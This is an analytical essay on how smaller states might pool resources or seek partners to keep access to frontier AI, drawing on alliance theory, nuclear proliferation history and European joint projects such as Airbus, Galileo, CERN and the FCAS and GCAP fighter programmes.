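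Entrapment in AI can happen without a war. An American rule may force a country whose data centres run on American chips to turn away Chinese customers, and China could then retaliate against that country. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally and so drew the United States into war. That finding should reassure Americans more than their allies, because it covers only the stronger partner. The United States often avoided being drawn in by attaching conditions to its promises, and a smaller state has less power to demand such conditions.

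### Who pays for a joint project

Smaller states that ally with one another avoid depending on a single protector, but they have to agree on who pays. Suppose five states, A to E, could build an AI system together for $28 billion. It would be worth $12 billion to A, $10 billion to B, $8 billion to C, $6 billion to D and $4 billion to E. No state would build it alone, because even A would lose $16 billion. The system would be worth $40 billion to the five states together, $12 billion more than it costs.

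If all five pay in proportion to what the system is worth to them, each pays 70% of that amount. But A, B and C together value the system at $30 billion, which is enough to cover the cost without the other two. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens if D and E refuse to pay and the other three go ahead.

| State | Value of the system | Payment if all pay | Gain if all pay | Payment if D and E refuse | Gain if D and E refuse |
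|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 6.0 |
| E | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

D and E are free-riding, or benefiting from something that others pay for. They take $10 billion of the $12 billion gain. A, B and C still do slightly better than if they built nothing, and none of them can now leave without ending the project. But any of the five could try to free-ride at the start, since the other four could cover the cost. If they all wait for someone else to pay, nobody builds the system.

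The result changes if the partners can shut out states that don't pay. D then has to choose between a gain of $1.8 billion and nothing, so it pays. The partners have to be willing to carry out this threat, even though doing so would waste $6 billion of benefit if D's use of the system cost them nothing.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this kind of reasoning to NATO. In their model, a large country buys as much defence as it wants for itself. This gives its small ally more protection than the ally would have bought alone, so the ally has little reason to add any. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, countries with larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was an exception at 7.7%, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola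 and had its own reasons to keep a large army.

NATO's shared pipelines and depots showed the opposite pattern, as smaller countries tended to pay a larger share of their income. Members had negotiated what percentage of any addition each would pay, so no country could leave the next pipeline to others. Many of the smaller members also got the construction work and kept the facilities, which probably made them more willing to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend such fixed percentages as a remedy for free-riding. Two decades later, *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* still described the meaning of their claim about NATO as "very much in doubt".

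A leading power may not want its allies to pay more. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* argues that a protector must choose between sharing costs and keeping control, because allies that build up their own forces can act more independently. Likewise, an ally that built its own large data centres would save the United States money but have less reason to follow its lead.

### Which AI goods can partners withhold?

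Compute is easy to withhold. The owner of a data centre can lock out a user, and an hour of chip time that one country uses isn't available to another. Access to a closed model is also easy to withhold, because users send their requests to the developer's machines. Published research is available to everyone, including states that paid nothing, and so are the weights of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded them. Unpublished training methods fall in between, since a developer can keep them secret for a while but they tend to leak.

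A joint project therefore faces an awkward choice about whether to publish its model. If it does, D and E can download the model for free and may refuse to pay for the next one. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge users, but other states then depend on the coalition much as they now depend on American companies. The partners could also publish the model and charge for the compute to run it.

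For a state outside such a project, openness is plainly better. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes foreign open-source models as much safer to rely on than foreign proprietary ones. The state still depends somewhat on the developer, who can decide not to publish the next version.

### Where AI differs from defence

Traditional alliances pool armies to deter or defeat an attack, while AI partnerships pool inputs such as chips and researchers, or secure access to what someone else has built. Olson and Zeckhauser would not have called all of these partnerships alliances. They saw no reason to use the word for "a mere transaction in private goods", such as a deal for military base sites, because enemies could make the same trade. By that standard, a state that provides land and electricity in return for chips is only a trading partner.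 It becomes an ally if both sides also want something that neither can keep from the other, such as fewer cyberattacks or a weaker China.

The difference also affects bargaining power. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that small states usually have the advantage in a military alliance. The United States couldn't credibly threaten to leave Belgium undefended, because a Soviet conquest of Belgium would have hurt the United States too. Withholding an AI model does the United States much less harm. American companies lose sales, and some customers may switch to Chinese models, but the United States can reverse the decision within weeks. Smaller states therefore have less bargaining power over access to AI models than one might expect from NATO's history.

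A government that runs its tax office on a foreign AI model needs the supplier every working day, whereas military allies mainly need each other in a war. The supplier can also cut off access in peacetime.

Armies are also easier to pool than compute. If an alliance wants 20 divisions and gets 10, the 10 are still useful, but a coalition that raises half the compute needed for a frontier model may end up with a model no better than one it could have downloaded for free. Walt's theory is also hard to apply because the state most able to cut off a smaller state's AI is the most attractive supplier. A government may fear China's army and America's export controls at the same time.

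### Four strategies

The paper from Chatham House, a London think tank, sets out four strategies for middle powers:

- *Specialise.* A state with a strong industry can make itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with lithography machines and Taiwan with chip fabrication. This takes large investments and some luck, since nobody knows which companies will matter in the 2030s. A state can also lose its asset. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss for Britain.
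- *Align.* A state can commit itself to one leading power in return for access and security, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States. This suits states that face serious military threats or have little technical capacity. They lose access to the rival's technology and are exposed if their partner's priorities change. Chatham House advises them to put the terms in writing, including when the partner may suspend access, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems.
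- *Share.* States that reject alignment and can't specialise alone can pool money, compute and bargaining power. They need a common threat, mutual trust and a way to enforce discipline. A small group, such as the Nordic countries, may find this easier than the whole EU.
- *Hedge.* A technically strong state can combine American, Chinese, European and domestic systems so that it can switch if one supplier cuts it off. Chatham House thinks this suits Japan and Singapore. It requires skilled staff and careful purchasing rules, and it may make all the suppliers suspicious.

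Specialising and hedging are largely forms of internal balancing, while aligning and sharing require a partner. Aligning requires a state to give up some autonomy, as Morrow described, and sharing creates a free-riding problem. States can also share without aiming for the frontier. Chatham House expects sharing to give the EU some autonomy and bargaining power but says that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader". A partnership with those aims would fail the third test for seeking allies to keep pace.

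States can combine these strategies. A country that makes an essential component can demand better terms when it aligns, and one that can switch suppliers has less to fear from abandonment.

### Four possible worlds

The best strategy also depends on how AI develops. The Carnegie Endowment's matrix, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, sorts possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and by the frontier premium, which is how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or free ones. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The matrix names the other three combinations as follows.

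| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that others can't copy. They also stop competitors from training cheaper models on their systems' outputs, so a state that loses access has no good substitute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise some middle powers to specialise in something the United States would hate to lose. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a similar future in which a middle power has to pick a patron, and adds that even an indispensable ally needs its patron to trust it to enforce export controls and protect the models from theft.

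The two axes also suggest what suits the other worlds. In Tiered Access, the best models are still hard to replace, but slower progress gives governments time to negotiate written guarantees. Sharing also makes the most sense here, because a coalition may need years to agree on funding and build a data centre, and it has a better chance of catching up if the frontier moves slowly. When the gap is small, a free model may be nearly as good as anything the coalition could build.

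In Transform or Die, powerful AI is cheap and changes quickly, so a state's main problem is adjusting its economy in time. Hedging works well because there are many suppliers. In Adopt for Advantage, states have more time, and those that use AI best gain the most. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That argument is weaker if the gap is large, because a foreign government could then withdraw the model that all this adaptation depends on.

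The two axes are linked. If progress comes mainly from using more compute, it may be fast and also widen the gap, which makes Chokepoint World more likely than if the axes were independent. The world may also move from one corner to another after a government has chosen its strategy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore favour strategies that work in several worlds, and consider a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost all of them. They warn against waiting for certainty, since Taiwan would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

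Forethought, a research organisation, suggests other ways to secure access, such as hosting data centres for frontier companies, buying shares in them and using their models so widely that losing the business would seriously harm the companies. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) objects to a related proposal to combine Europe's industrial expertise with American frontier models, and expects such integration to leave Europe even more captive to American companies. Both could be right, since ties that make a supplier reluctant to leave also make it harder for the customer to leave. The June ban also showed that a company's wish to keep its foreign customers can't protect them from a decision by the American government.

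## Nuclear weapons: allies, cut-offs and secret partnerships

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. At least 29 states have worked towards them. Of these, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article on political scientist Vipin Narang's research. Only two of the 19 were superpowers. For most of the others, the outcome depended largely on whether a stronger state helped them, stopped them or tolerated their efforts.

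### Four ways to pursue a bomb

Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), distinguishes four strategies:

- *Sprinting.* A state builds a bomb as fast as it can, because it is too strong for others to stop.
- *Sheltered pursuit.* A major power could stop the programme but tolerates it, because it needs the state for something else. The United States did this for Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.
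- *Hiding.* A state that others could stop, and that has no such protector, works in secret.
- *Hedging.* A state acquires much of the technology but stops short of building a weapon.

In *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the book, Switzer (2024) puts the number of hiders at ten. Those ten and the states on MIT's lists account for all 19 states that tried to build a bomb.

| Strategy | States that tried | States that succeeded |
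|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | 6 | 6 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India) |
| Sheltered pursuit | 3 | 3 (Israel, Pakistan, North Korea) |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 (South Africa) |

These rates are of limited use to a government choosing a strategy. Only major powers can sprint, and Switzer notes that they all have nuclear weapons already. Sheltered states have a perfect record partly because a state only counts as sheltered if its protector lets it continue. If the United States had stopped Pakistan, Pakistan would probably count as a failed hider. The low success rate of hiding is more informative. Israeli jets destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, when Syria was, in Narang's words, "within weeks of the finish line".

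*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) explains three kinds of hedging as the first branches of a decision tree. A state with no pressing threat, such as Brazil, develops the technology without deciding whether to build a bomb. A state that is under threat but has a protector, such as Japan, keeps the option in case the protector lets it down. The third kind occurs when a state faces a threat without a protector but cannot agree at home on whether to build a bomb, as happened in Sweden and Switzerland.

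Hedging can also be a way to bargain. When Japan's security worsens, its politicians tend to mention the possibility of a Japanese bomb, and the United States responds by reaffirming its promise of protection. Switzer describes how West Germany likewise got the United States to lend it nuclear weapons, and calls this "reverse leverage", where a weaker state gets concessions from the power it depends on.

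Narang's model classifies over 85% of historical cases correctly, according to MIT. But Switzer considers it a rule of thumb rather than a testable theory. States usually want a bomb because they feel threatened, so asking first whether they feel threatened adds little. A signed defence pact also matters less than whether the weaker ally believes in it.

### Britain, 1943–1958

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Britain began the first project to design such a bomb in 1941 and helped convince the United States that one could be built. But separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, or making the alternative, plutonium, required enormous plants that only the United States could afford to build during the war.

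Churchill and Roosevelt signed the secret Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Under it, the two countries would pool their resources, and neither would, without the other's consent, use the bomb against a third country or share information with one. Britain contributed research, scientists and materials, and gave the United States a veto over British commercial and industrial uses of nuclear energy after the war.

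The partnership didn't last long in peacetime. On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which cut off the flow of nuclear information to other countries, including wartime allies. Britain had relied on a secret commitment from one American leader, Roosevelt, but by then he was dead and Churchill was out of office. The commitment did little to restrain Congress, which had passed the law without knowing what the Quebec Agreement promised.

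On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb alone. They feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs and that Britain would lose its status as a great power. The government told Parliament in May 1948, and Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

British leaders hoped that this would persuade the Americans to cooperate again, but a month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, which put Britain several years behind again. Britain also built bombs slowly and had only ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, so the United States agreed to supply American bombs for British aircraft until Britain had enough of its own.

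In November 1957, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design. On 3 July 1958, Britain and the United States signed an agreement to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, which the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called "the Great Prize". The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also contributed to the agreement, because the shock made Washington keener to work with allied scientists.

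France also later got American help once it had shown that it could manage without it. It tested its first bomb in 1960 without American help, and the United States began secretly assisting its nuclear programme in 1969. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the French said that this saved them "time and money" on their missiles.

### France, Italy and West Germany, 1957–1958

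In January 1957, the French and West German defence ministers agreed to cooperate on weapons research. West Germany had promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, and British officials worried that it might get around the promise by working with France. They also feared the Soviet reaction.

In an August memorandum to Washington, Isenbergh (1957), the special assistant for atomic energy at the American embassy in Paris, recorded what the French defence minister had told American diplomats. The minister said that weapons West Germany couldn't make at home could be manufactured in France, tested jointly in Algeria and stored in both countries, but that the arrangement did not include atomic materials. The embassy thought France was unlikely to help West Germany get a bomb.

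By the end of the year, France, Italy and West Germany had a pact to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, call it the only project of its kind involving France and West Germany. They link it to two events that weakened European faith in American protection. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States forced Britain and France to withdraw after they attacked Egypt. Then, after Sputnik, it seemed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach American cities, which made it less certain that an American president would risk nuclear war to defend Europe.

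Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in the summer of 1958 and ended the nuclear part of the project. He wanted a national bomb, and France could build one without its partners. West Germany had no such alternative. It relied on American weapons stationed on its territory, over which it had little control, and in 1969 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising never to acquire nuclear weapons of its own.

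Some cooperation among the three countries continued. The Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) is a set of Italian progress reports on the pact. According to the archive's catalogue, they concern "co-owned nuclear weapons", which is hard to reconcile with de Gaulle's decision two years earlier. The catalogue entry may be loosely worded, or some planning may have continued after the project ended.

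### France and Israel at Dimona

Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, began looking for a way to get nuclear weapons in 1955 and gave the task to Shimon Peres, a 32-year-old defence official. Peres thought Israel should buy as complete a package as possible from abroad. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) recounts that Israel asked the United States for a 10-megawatt reactor and ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The United States was willing to supply them only under strict inspections, because such a reactor could produce plutonium, and Israel dropped the request.

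France, which had fought alongside Israel in the Suez campaign and was working towards its own bomb, asked for less. In October 1957, Peres signed a deal for technical help and a large plutonium-producing reactor, to be built near Dimona in the Negev desert. According to the Center for Israel Education, the French prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, signed the letter of approval on 1 October, the day he was voted out of office, and dated it 30 September to make sure it was valid. He had been defence minister earlier that year, when the ministry assured the Americans that its work with West Germany did not involve atomic materials.

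In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which was surplus from Britain's weapons programme and was shipped directly from Britain. Israel promised Norway to use it only for peaceful purposes. Israel also accepted a small research reactor from the United States, partly as cover for its larger one.

The Americans missed several clues. In April 1958, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor, and intelligence officials assumed he meant the small American one. In June 1959, Norwegian officials told an American official about the heavy water, but the CIA and top State Department officials did not see the report until December 1960. In the summer of 1960, an employee of the company installing the small reactor mentioned the French project to American diplomats. That September, the American ambassador asked about a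 large building site during a helicopter tour, and an Israeli official improvised, saying it was a textile plant.

By then construction had been under way for about two years. Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if the United States had discovered it a year or two earlier, because early pressure on France and Norway could have cut off its supplies. De Gaulle ordered an end to French nuclear help for Israel, but French companies kept working on the reactor.

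Washington suspected a weapons programme and reacted cautiously. President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and Israel had strong support in the United States. President Kennedy pressed Israel much harder, but Israel kept the most important part of the site hidden, a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (Al Majalla, *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*). An American intelligence report had correctly identified the plant and its purpose in December 1960, but later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s (Burr and Cohen, 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*).

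Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the 1967 war, according to the history site Bunk. President Nixon later accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept it secret. Narang counts Israel as sheltered by the United States, but for the project's first few years Israel hid it mainly from the Americans.

### The Condor II missile

Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Its aircraft had performed badly far out at sea, and France had stopped supplying it with missiles during the war. The Argentine air force therefore wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. This missile, the Condor II, was meant to carry a 500-kilogram warhead more than 1,000 kilometres.

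Egypt and Iraq joined because they wanted a missile that could hit Israel. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes how the three divided the work. Iraq promised just over three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion. Argentina hosted the project, developed the solid fuel and brought in its European suppliers. Egypt acted as a middleman and used its good relations with Washington. The plan was to develop the missile in Argentina and then "pass the cookbook to Egypt and Iraq", as an American official put it in the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*.

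None of the three could make the most difficult parts. Companies in West Germany, Italy and France supplied guidance systems, motors and launchers, and more than 150 West European engineers worked on the missile. American officials noticed that it resembled their own Pershing II, which some of the same companies had helped to build, and began investigating in 1986. The following year, the G7 countries agreed on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary limits on missile technology exports that covered many of the Condor's suppliers.

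In 1988, American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials illegally. Helmy later pleaded guilty to exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed the defence minister over the affair. In 1989, Egypt left the project and Iraq stopped paying.

Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to finish the Condor II missile without partners, at a time when prices were rising by 40% a month. When its new president, Carlos Menem, visited Washington in September 1989, officials there warned that Argentina could lose American credit if it kept the missile. Menem officially ended the programme by November 1990, according to a CIA report cited by FAS, but spent the next year fighting the air force for control of it. By 1993, Argentina had shipped important parts to the United States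 and decided to tear down the plant. In return, the United States allowed it to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. The missile never flew, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

Outside pressure was only part of the reason. Iraq ran short of money after its long war with Iran and a fall in oil prices, and the missile still had serious guidance problems. Pressure on the suppliers made these difficulties harder to solve, and the American offer made it easier for Menem to give up the missile.

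### Allies that gave up their programmes

Protectors have also made allies abandon weapons they wanted. South Korea began a secret nuclear programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. It arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger both the financing for South Korea's power reactors and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

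Taiwan's programme began after China tested its first bomb in 1964, and relied on a Canadian research reactor that could produce plutonium. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to separate any, but some of the work continued. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

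Both depended on the United States for their defence and had no other ally to replace it, so American threats were hard to ignore. The fear of abandonment that had led them to seek a bomb also gave them a reason to stop. Pakistan was in a better position in the 1980s because the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

### What decided the outcomes

The effect of a cut-off depended heavily on who controlled the scarce input and whether it had already been handed over. France delivered a reactor to Israel, and nobody could easily take it back. South Korea had only a contract for its plutonium plant, and the contract was easy to cancel. Argentina had its own factory but still needed Iraqi money and European guidance systems. Britain lost access to American plants and information, but its scientists brought home much of what they had learned, and it could pay for its own reactors.

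Any partner could leave, and the effect on the others depended on what they already had by then. West Germany and Italy had little more than an agreement when France pulled out. Of the three tests for seeking allies to keep pace, they met two, a signed commitment and a clear aim, but they had hardly begun to pool resources. The Quebec Agreement met all three, but Britain still lost the United States as a partner within three years.

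Early discovery hurt the secret projects. The United States learned about the Condor before the missile could fly, and about Dimona when the reactor was already under construction. But discovery is not enough if the country that makes it won't act, as American policy towards Israel showed. Discovery also played no clear part in ending the French, Italian and West German project, which de Gaulle stopped for France's own reasons.

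Changes of leader mattered at least as much as discovery. De Gaulle and Menem each inherited a joint project and ended it, and neither signatory of the Quebec Agreement was still in office when Congress passed the McMahon Act. The Dimona project might have ended too if Bourgès-Maunoury had left the letter for a successor to sign. These few well-known cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that a smaller state should secure delivery of as much as it can before its partner's next election.

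### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The nuclear cases resemble AI most closely in how suppliers behave. A few countries control the inputs, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and a supplier worried about its enemies may cut off its friends as well. The McMahon Act cut off Britain in 1946, and the American order of June 2026 cut off every ally at once. Suppliers can also act together, as they did in the case of the Condor. A coalition that needs American chips, Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory has as many possible points of failure as Argentina had.

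The AI race would resemble the nuclear one much more closely if AI turned out to give its leader a decisive strategic advantage. A leading power that believed this might press an ally to give up its frontier project, as the United States pressed South Korea to give up its plutonium plant. So far, the American restrictions of 2026 limit who may use certain chips and models, but don't require allies to stop building their own.

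The comparison is much weaker for what a state has at the end. Britain's fourteen bombs in 1956 could have destroyed Soviet cities however many bombs the United States had. A bomb still deters when others have better ones, but an AI model can fall behind within months. Britain took 69 months from its decision to its first test. At Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, the computing power of newly sold AI chips would grow about 200-fold in that time. A coalition that spent 69 months building exactly what it first planned would finish with something nearly worthless at the frontier. It would have to keep raising its budget to stay in the race.

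Nuclear weapons do become outdated as a way to impress an ally. Britain's first bomb lost much of its value for that purpose within a month because the hydrogen bomb overtook it, which is partly why it didn't restore American cooperation. A smaller state that hoped to regain access to American AI by building its own model would face the same problem with every new release.

Another large difference is that AI is sold commercially. No government sold nuclear bombs to the public, but AI companies want as many customers as possible and lose money when a government makes them cut customers off. Most smaller states can therefore buy very good AI without any alliance. They can also download an open-weight model and keep it. The closest nuclear equivalent to a closed model is the American bombs stationed in West Germany, which gave the country some protection but very little control.

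A state can also rent compute, which makes an AI project easier to start than a nuclear weapons project was for Britain or Israel. If the supplier ends the lease during training, the state may be left with only an unfinished model, whereas Israel still had its reactor when the French government turned against the project. But training a leading model takes months rather than years, so the supplier has less time to change its mind. After training, the state can keep the model and run it on its own chips.

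The speed of AI progress undermines hedging more than other strategies. Japan can keep its reactors and engineers for decades and still expect to be able to build a useful bomb. But if a government trained a few hundred AI researchers, bought a cluster of chips and then waited to see whether it needed them, the chips would be outdated within a few years. The researchers would probably have left for companies where they could work on better models. To keep the option open, the government would have to keep building models and replacing chips, which costs nearly as much as taking part in the race.

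## Joint technology projects: Airbus, Galileo, CERN and fighter aircraft

Smaller states have sometimes caught up with the United States in advanced technology by working together. Abecassis and colleagues cite two such projects, the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN, as precedents for a multinational AI project. Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, and its joint fighter aircraft have a more mixed record.

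### Airbus

In 1967, France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop a large airliner together because American companies dominated the market. The British government pulled out in April 1969, but France and West Germany went ahead and founded the Airbus consortium in December 1970. It delivered its first aircraft, the A300, in 1974. After a Spanish company and British Aerospace joined, the French and German partners each held 37.9%, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%.

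Each partner built part of the aircraft. The French made the cockpit and assembled the planes in Toulouse, the Germans made most of the fuselage, and the Spanish made the tail. The British company Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings after its government had left the project. The first engines came from the American company General Electric.

For more than a year in 1976 and 1977, Airbus sold almost nothing. It survived because governments paid much of the cost of each new model through "launch aid", loans that Airbus repaid as it sold aircraft. If a model sold badly, the governments could lose their money. The United States challenged this system at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel put the total at about $15 billion over 40 years, according to a summary by USTR, the American trade office that brought the case. Leeham News (2010) quotes the panel's conclusion that, without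 launch aid, Airbus could not have launched any of its models when it did. The WTO later found that Boeing, Airbus's American rival, had also received unlawful subsidies.

Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after Airbus was founded. It delivered 305 to Boeing's 281, according to Aviation Strategy's *Where's the ordering cycle trough?* (2004). Fortune (2025) describes early infighting that hindered everything from product planning to manufacturing, and the partners didn't merge Airbus into a single company until 2001. Even after the merger, its German and French sites used incompatible versions of the same design software for the A380, so the wiring didn't fit, which contributed to a delay of about two years.

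Airbus shows that a coalition can catch up with an American leader in a commercial market, although that leader, Boeing, wasn't moving very fast. Boeing's 737 entered service in 1968 and the Airbus A320 in 1988, and both companies still sell updated versions of these planes.

### Galileo

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. The American system, GPS, was free to use and had been fully operational since 1995, but the American military controlled it and could degrade the signal or deny access to it. The EU, which then had 15 members, approved Galileo's development in March 2002. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that without Galileo Europe would become a vassal of the United States.

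The American government had tried to stop Galileo. In December 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's signals could interfere with military GPS. The signals would also have overlapped, so American forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war without jamming their own signal. In June 2004, the two sides signed an agreement that kept Galileo but changed its signal design to avoid the overlap, and both adopted a common civilian signal.

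Funding problems caused a longer delay. The European Commission had expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion to develop and deploy, with private companies paying two-thirds of the deployment cost. The companies saw little profit in competing with GPS, which was free, and the partnership collapsed in 2007. The EU then paid the full cost itself. By 2020, it had spent about €10 billion, including running costs. The first services began in December 2016, eight years late and 21 years after GPS became fully operational. Galileo's free signal is now at least as accurate as that of GPS, and most new phones use both.

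Members also competed for the work. Germany and Italy each got a control centre, and Spain withheld its agreement in 2007 until its partners offered it a ground centre too. Britain had paid more than £1 billion towards Galileo by the time it decided to leave the EU. The EU then barred Britain from secure work on the system's encrypted signal for governments. Britain studied building its own system but abandoned the idea in 2020.

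A coalition that trained its own AI model would face a similar commercial problem, because it would have to compete with free open-weight models. Judging by Galileo, private investors may leave, and governments would then have to pay for the security of having their own system.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. It now has 25 members, which pay according to their national income, and an annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs. The main accelerators are at one site on the French-Swiss border. Universities around the world build parts of the detectors and ship them there.

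CERN quickly matched American equipment. In 1959, its new accelerator was the most powerful in the world, though an American one overtook it the next year. American laboratories still made most of the big discoveries of the 1960s. CERN's discovery of the W and Z particles in 1983, 29 years after its founding, made it the scientific equal of the American laboratories. It took a clear lead partly because the US Congress cancelled a larger American accelerator in 1993. CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider, cost more than 4 billion francs and started up in 2008, 14 years after the members approved it.

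CERN has had fewer disputes over work than Airbus or Galileo. Its purchasing rules favour companies from countries that have received less than their share of contracts, but only if those companies match the lowest price. The members also have less to fight over because CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so no member can gain a commercial or military advantage by keeping them from the others.

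A shared AI laboratory could copy CERN's single site and fixed contributions. It would have trouble copying CERN's openness, because a frontier model can be worth billions of dollars and can help attackers break into computer networks. Members would have to negotiate who could use the model, who could sell it and which armed forces could have it, the kind of bargaining that CERN's treaty avoids.

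### Two fighter programmes

France and Germany agreed in July 2017 to develop the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter that would work with drones and a secure data network. Spain joined in 2019. The partners expected the system to cost about €100 billion and enter service in 2040.

Each country was entitled to a third of the work. Dassault, the French company that makes the Rafale fighter, was in charge of the new aircraft, while Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. Dassault feared that the two Airbus units could outvote it, according to Archambault's *How FCAS Can Move Forward* (2025). A Dassault executive complained of constant negotiations with Airbus over which subcontractor should do what (SLDinfo, *How to Manage the New Fighter Project*, 2025). Dassault later asked for 51% of the work (SLDinfo, *An Update on FCAS*, 2025). Airbus accepted Dassault's leadership but wouldn't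 give up its own share.

The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither capability. In June 2026, President Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to drop the fighter, as Rinke (2026) reports in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. Work on the data network is due to continue. After nine years, the three countries didn't have even a test aircraft, although the project would have passed all three tests for seeking allies to keep pace. They had signed binding agreements, spent money together and aimed for the most advanced kind of fighter.

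Britain, Italy and Japan launched the rival Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and want their fighter in service by 2035. In July 2026, they gave Edgewing, the joint company developing it, a £4.6 billion contract for 18 months of work. Britain had angered Japan by holding up the contract for months while it settled its defence budget. Britain then committed £8.6 billion to the programme over four years, more than the expected £6 billion, according to *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026).

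Edgewing's three shareholders, one from each country, also own a third each, so equal shares alone can't explain why FCAS failed. Two differences probably mattered more. The GCAP partners all need to replace older fighters at about the same time, and they put a joint company in charge rather than a company from one country. France also had an alternative. It had left the Eurofighter project in the 1980s and built the Rafale alone, and Dassault's chief executive told the French parliament in 2025 that the company could largely do the same again. A partner that can build alone has less reason to compromise, as West Germany and Italy learned when de Gaulle ended their nuclear project with France.

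Germany is now looking for new partners. Britain invited it to join GCAP in October, but Italy's defence minister reportedly proposed making it only an observer, like Canada, with no role in designing the aircraft. Italy and Japan reportedly feared delays and a smaller share of the work for their companies. The Italian government replied that observer status would be a first step towards full membership. Linnemann (2026) doubts this in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*. On 30 November, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, welcomed Germany's interest and stressed the need to coordinate with Britain and Japan (*Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026)).

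Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, plans to choose between GCAP and a new European project by the end of March 2027. The new project might include Sweden and Spain, but its aircraft wouldn't be ready until the early 2040s. Eight companies, most of them German, have formed a group to build a fighter, though Pistorius doesn't think German industry can build one alone. A state that waits to see whether an AI coalition works could end up in Germany's position, asking to join after the founders have divided the work.

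### Work in proportion to payment

Members of joint projects usually want their own companies to receive about as much work as their government pays for. Europeans call this *juste retour*, or fair return. It helps hold a coalition together because a government can tell taxpayers their money is creating jobs at home. It also reduces free-riding, since a state that doesn't pay gets no contracts.

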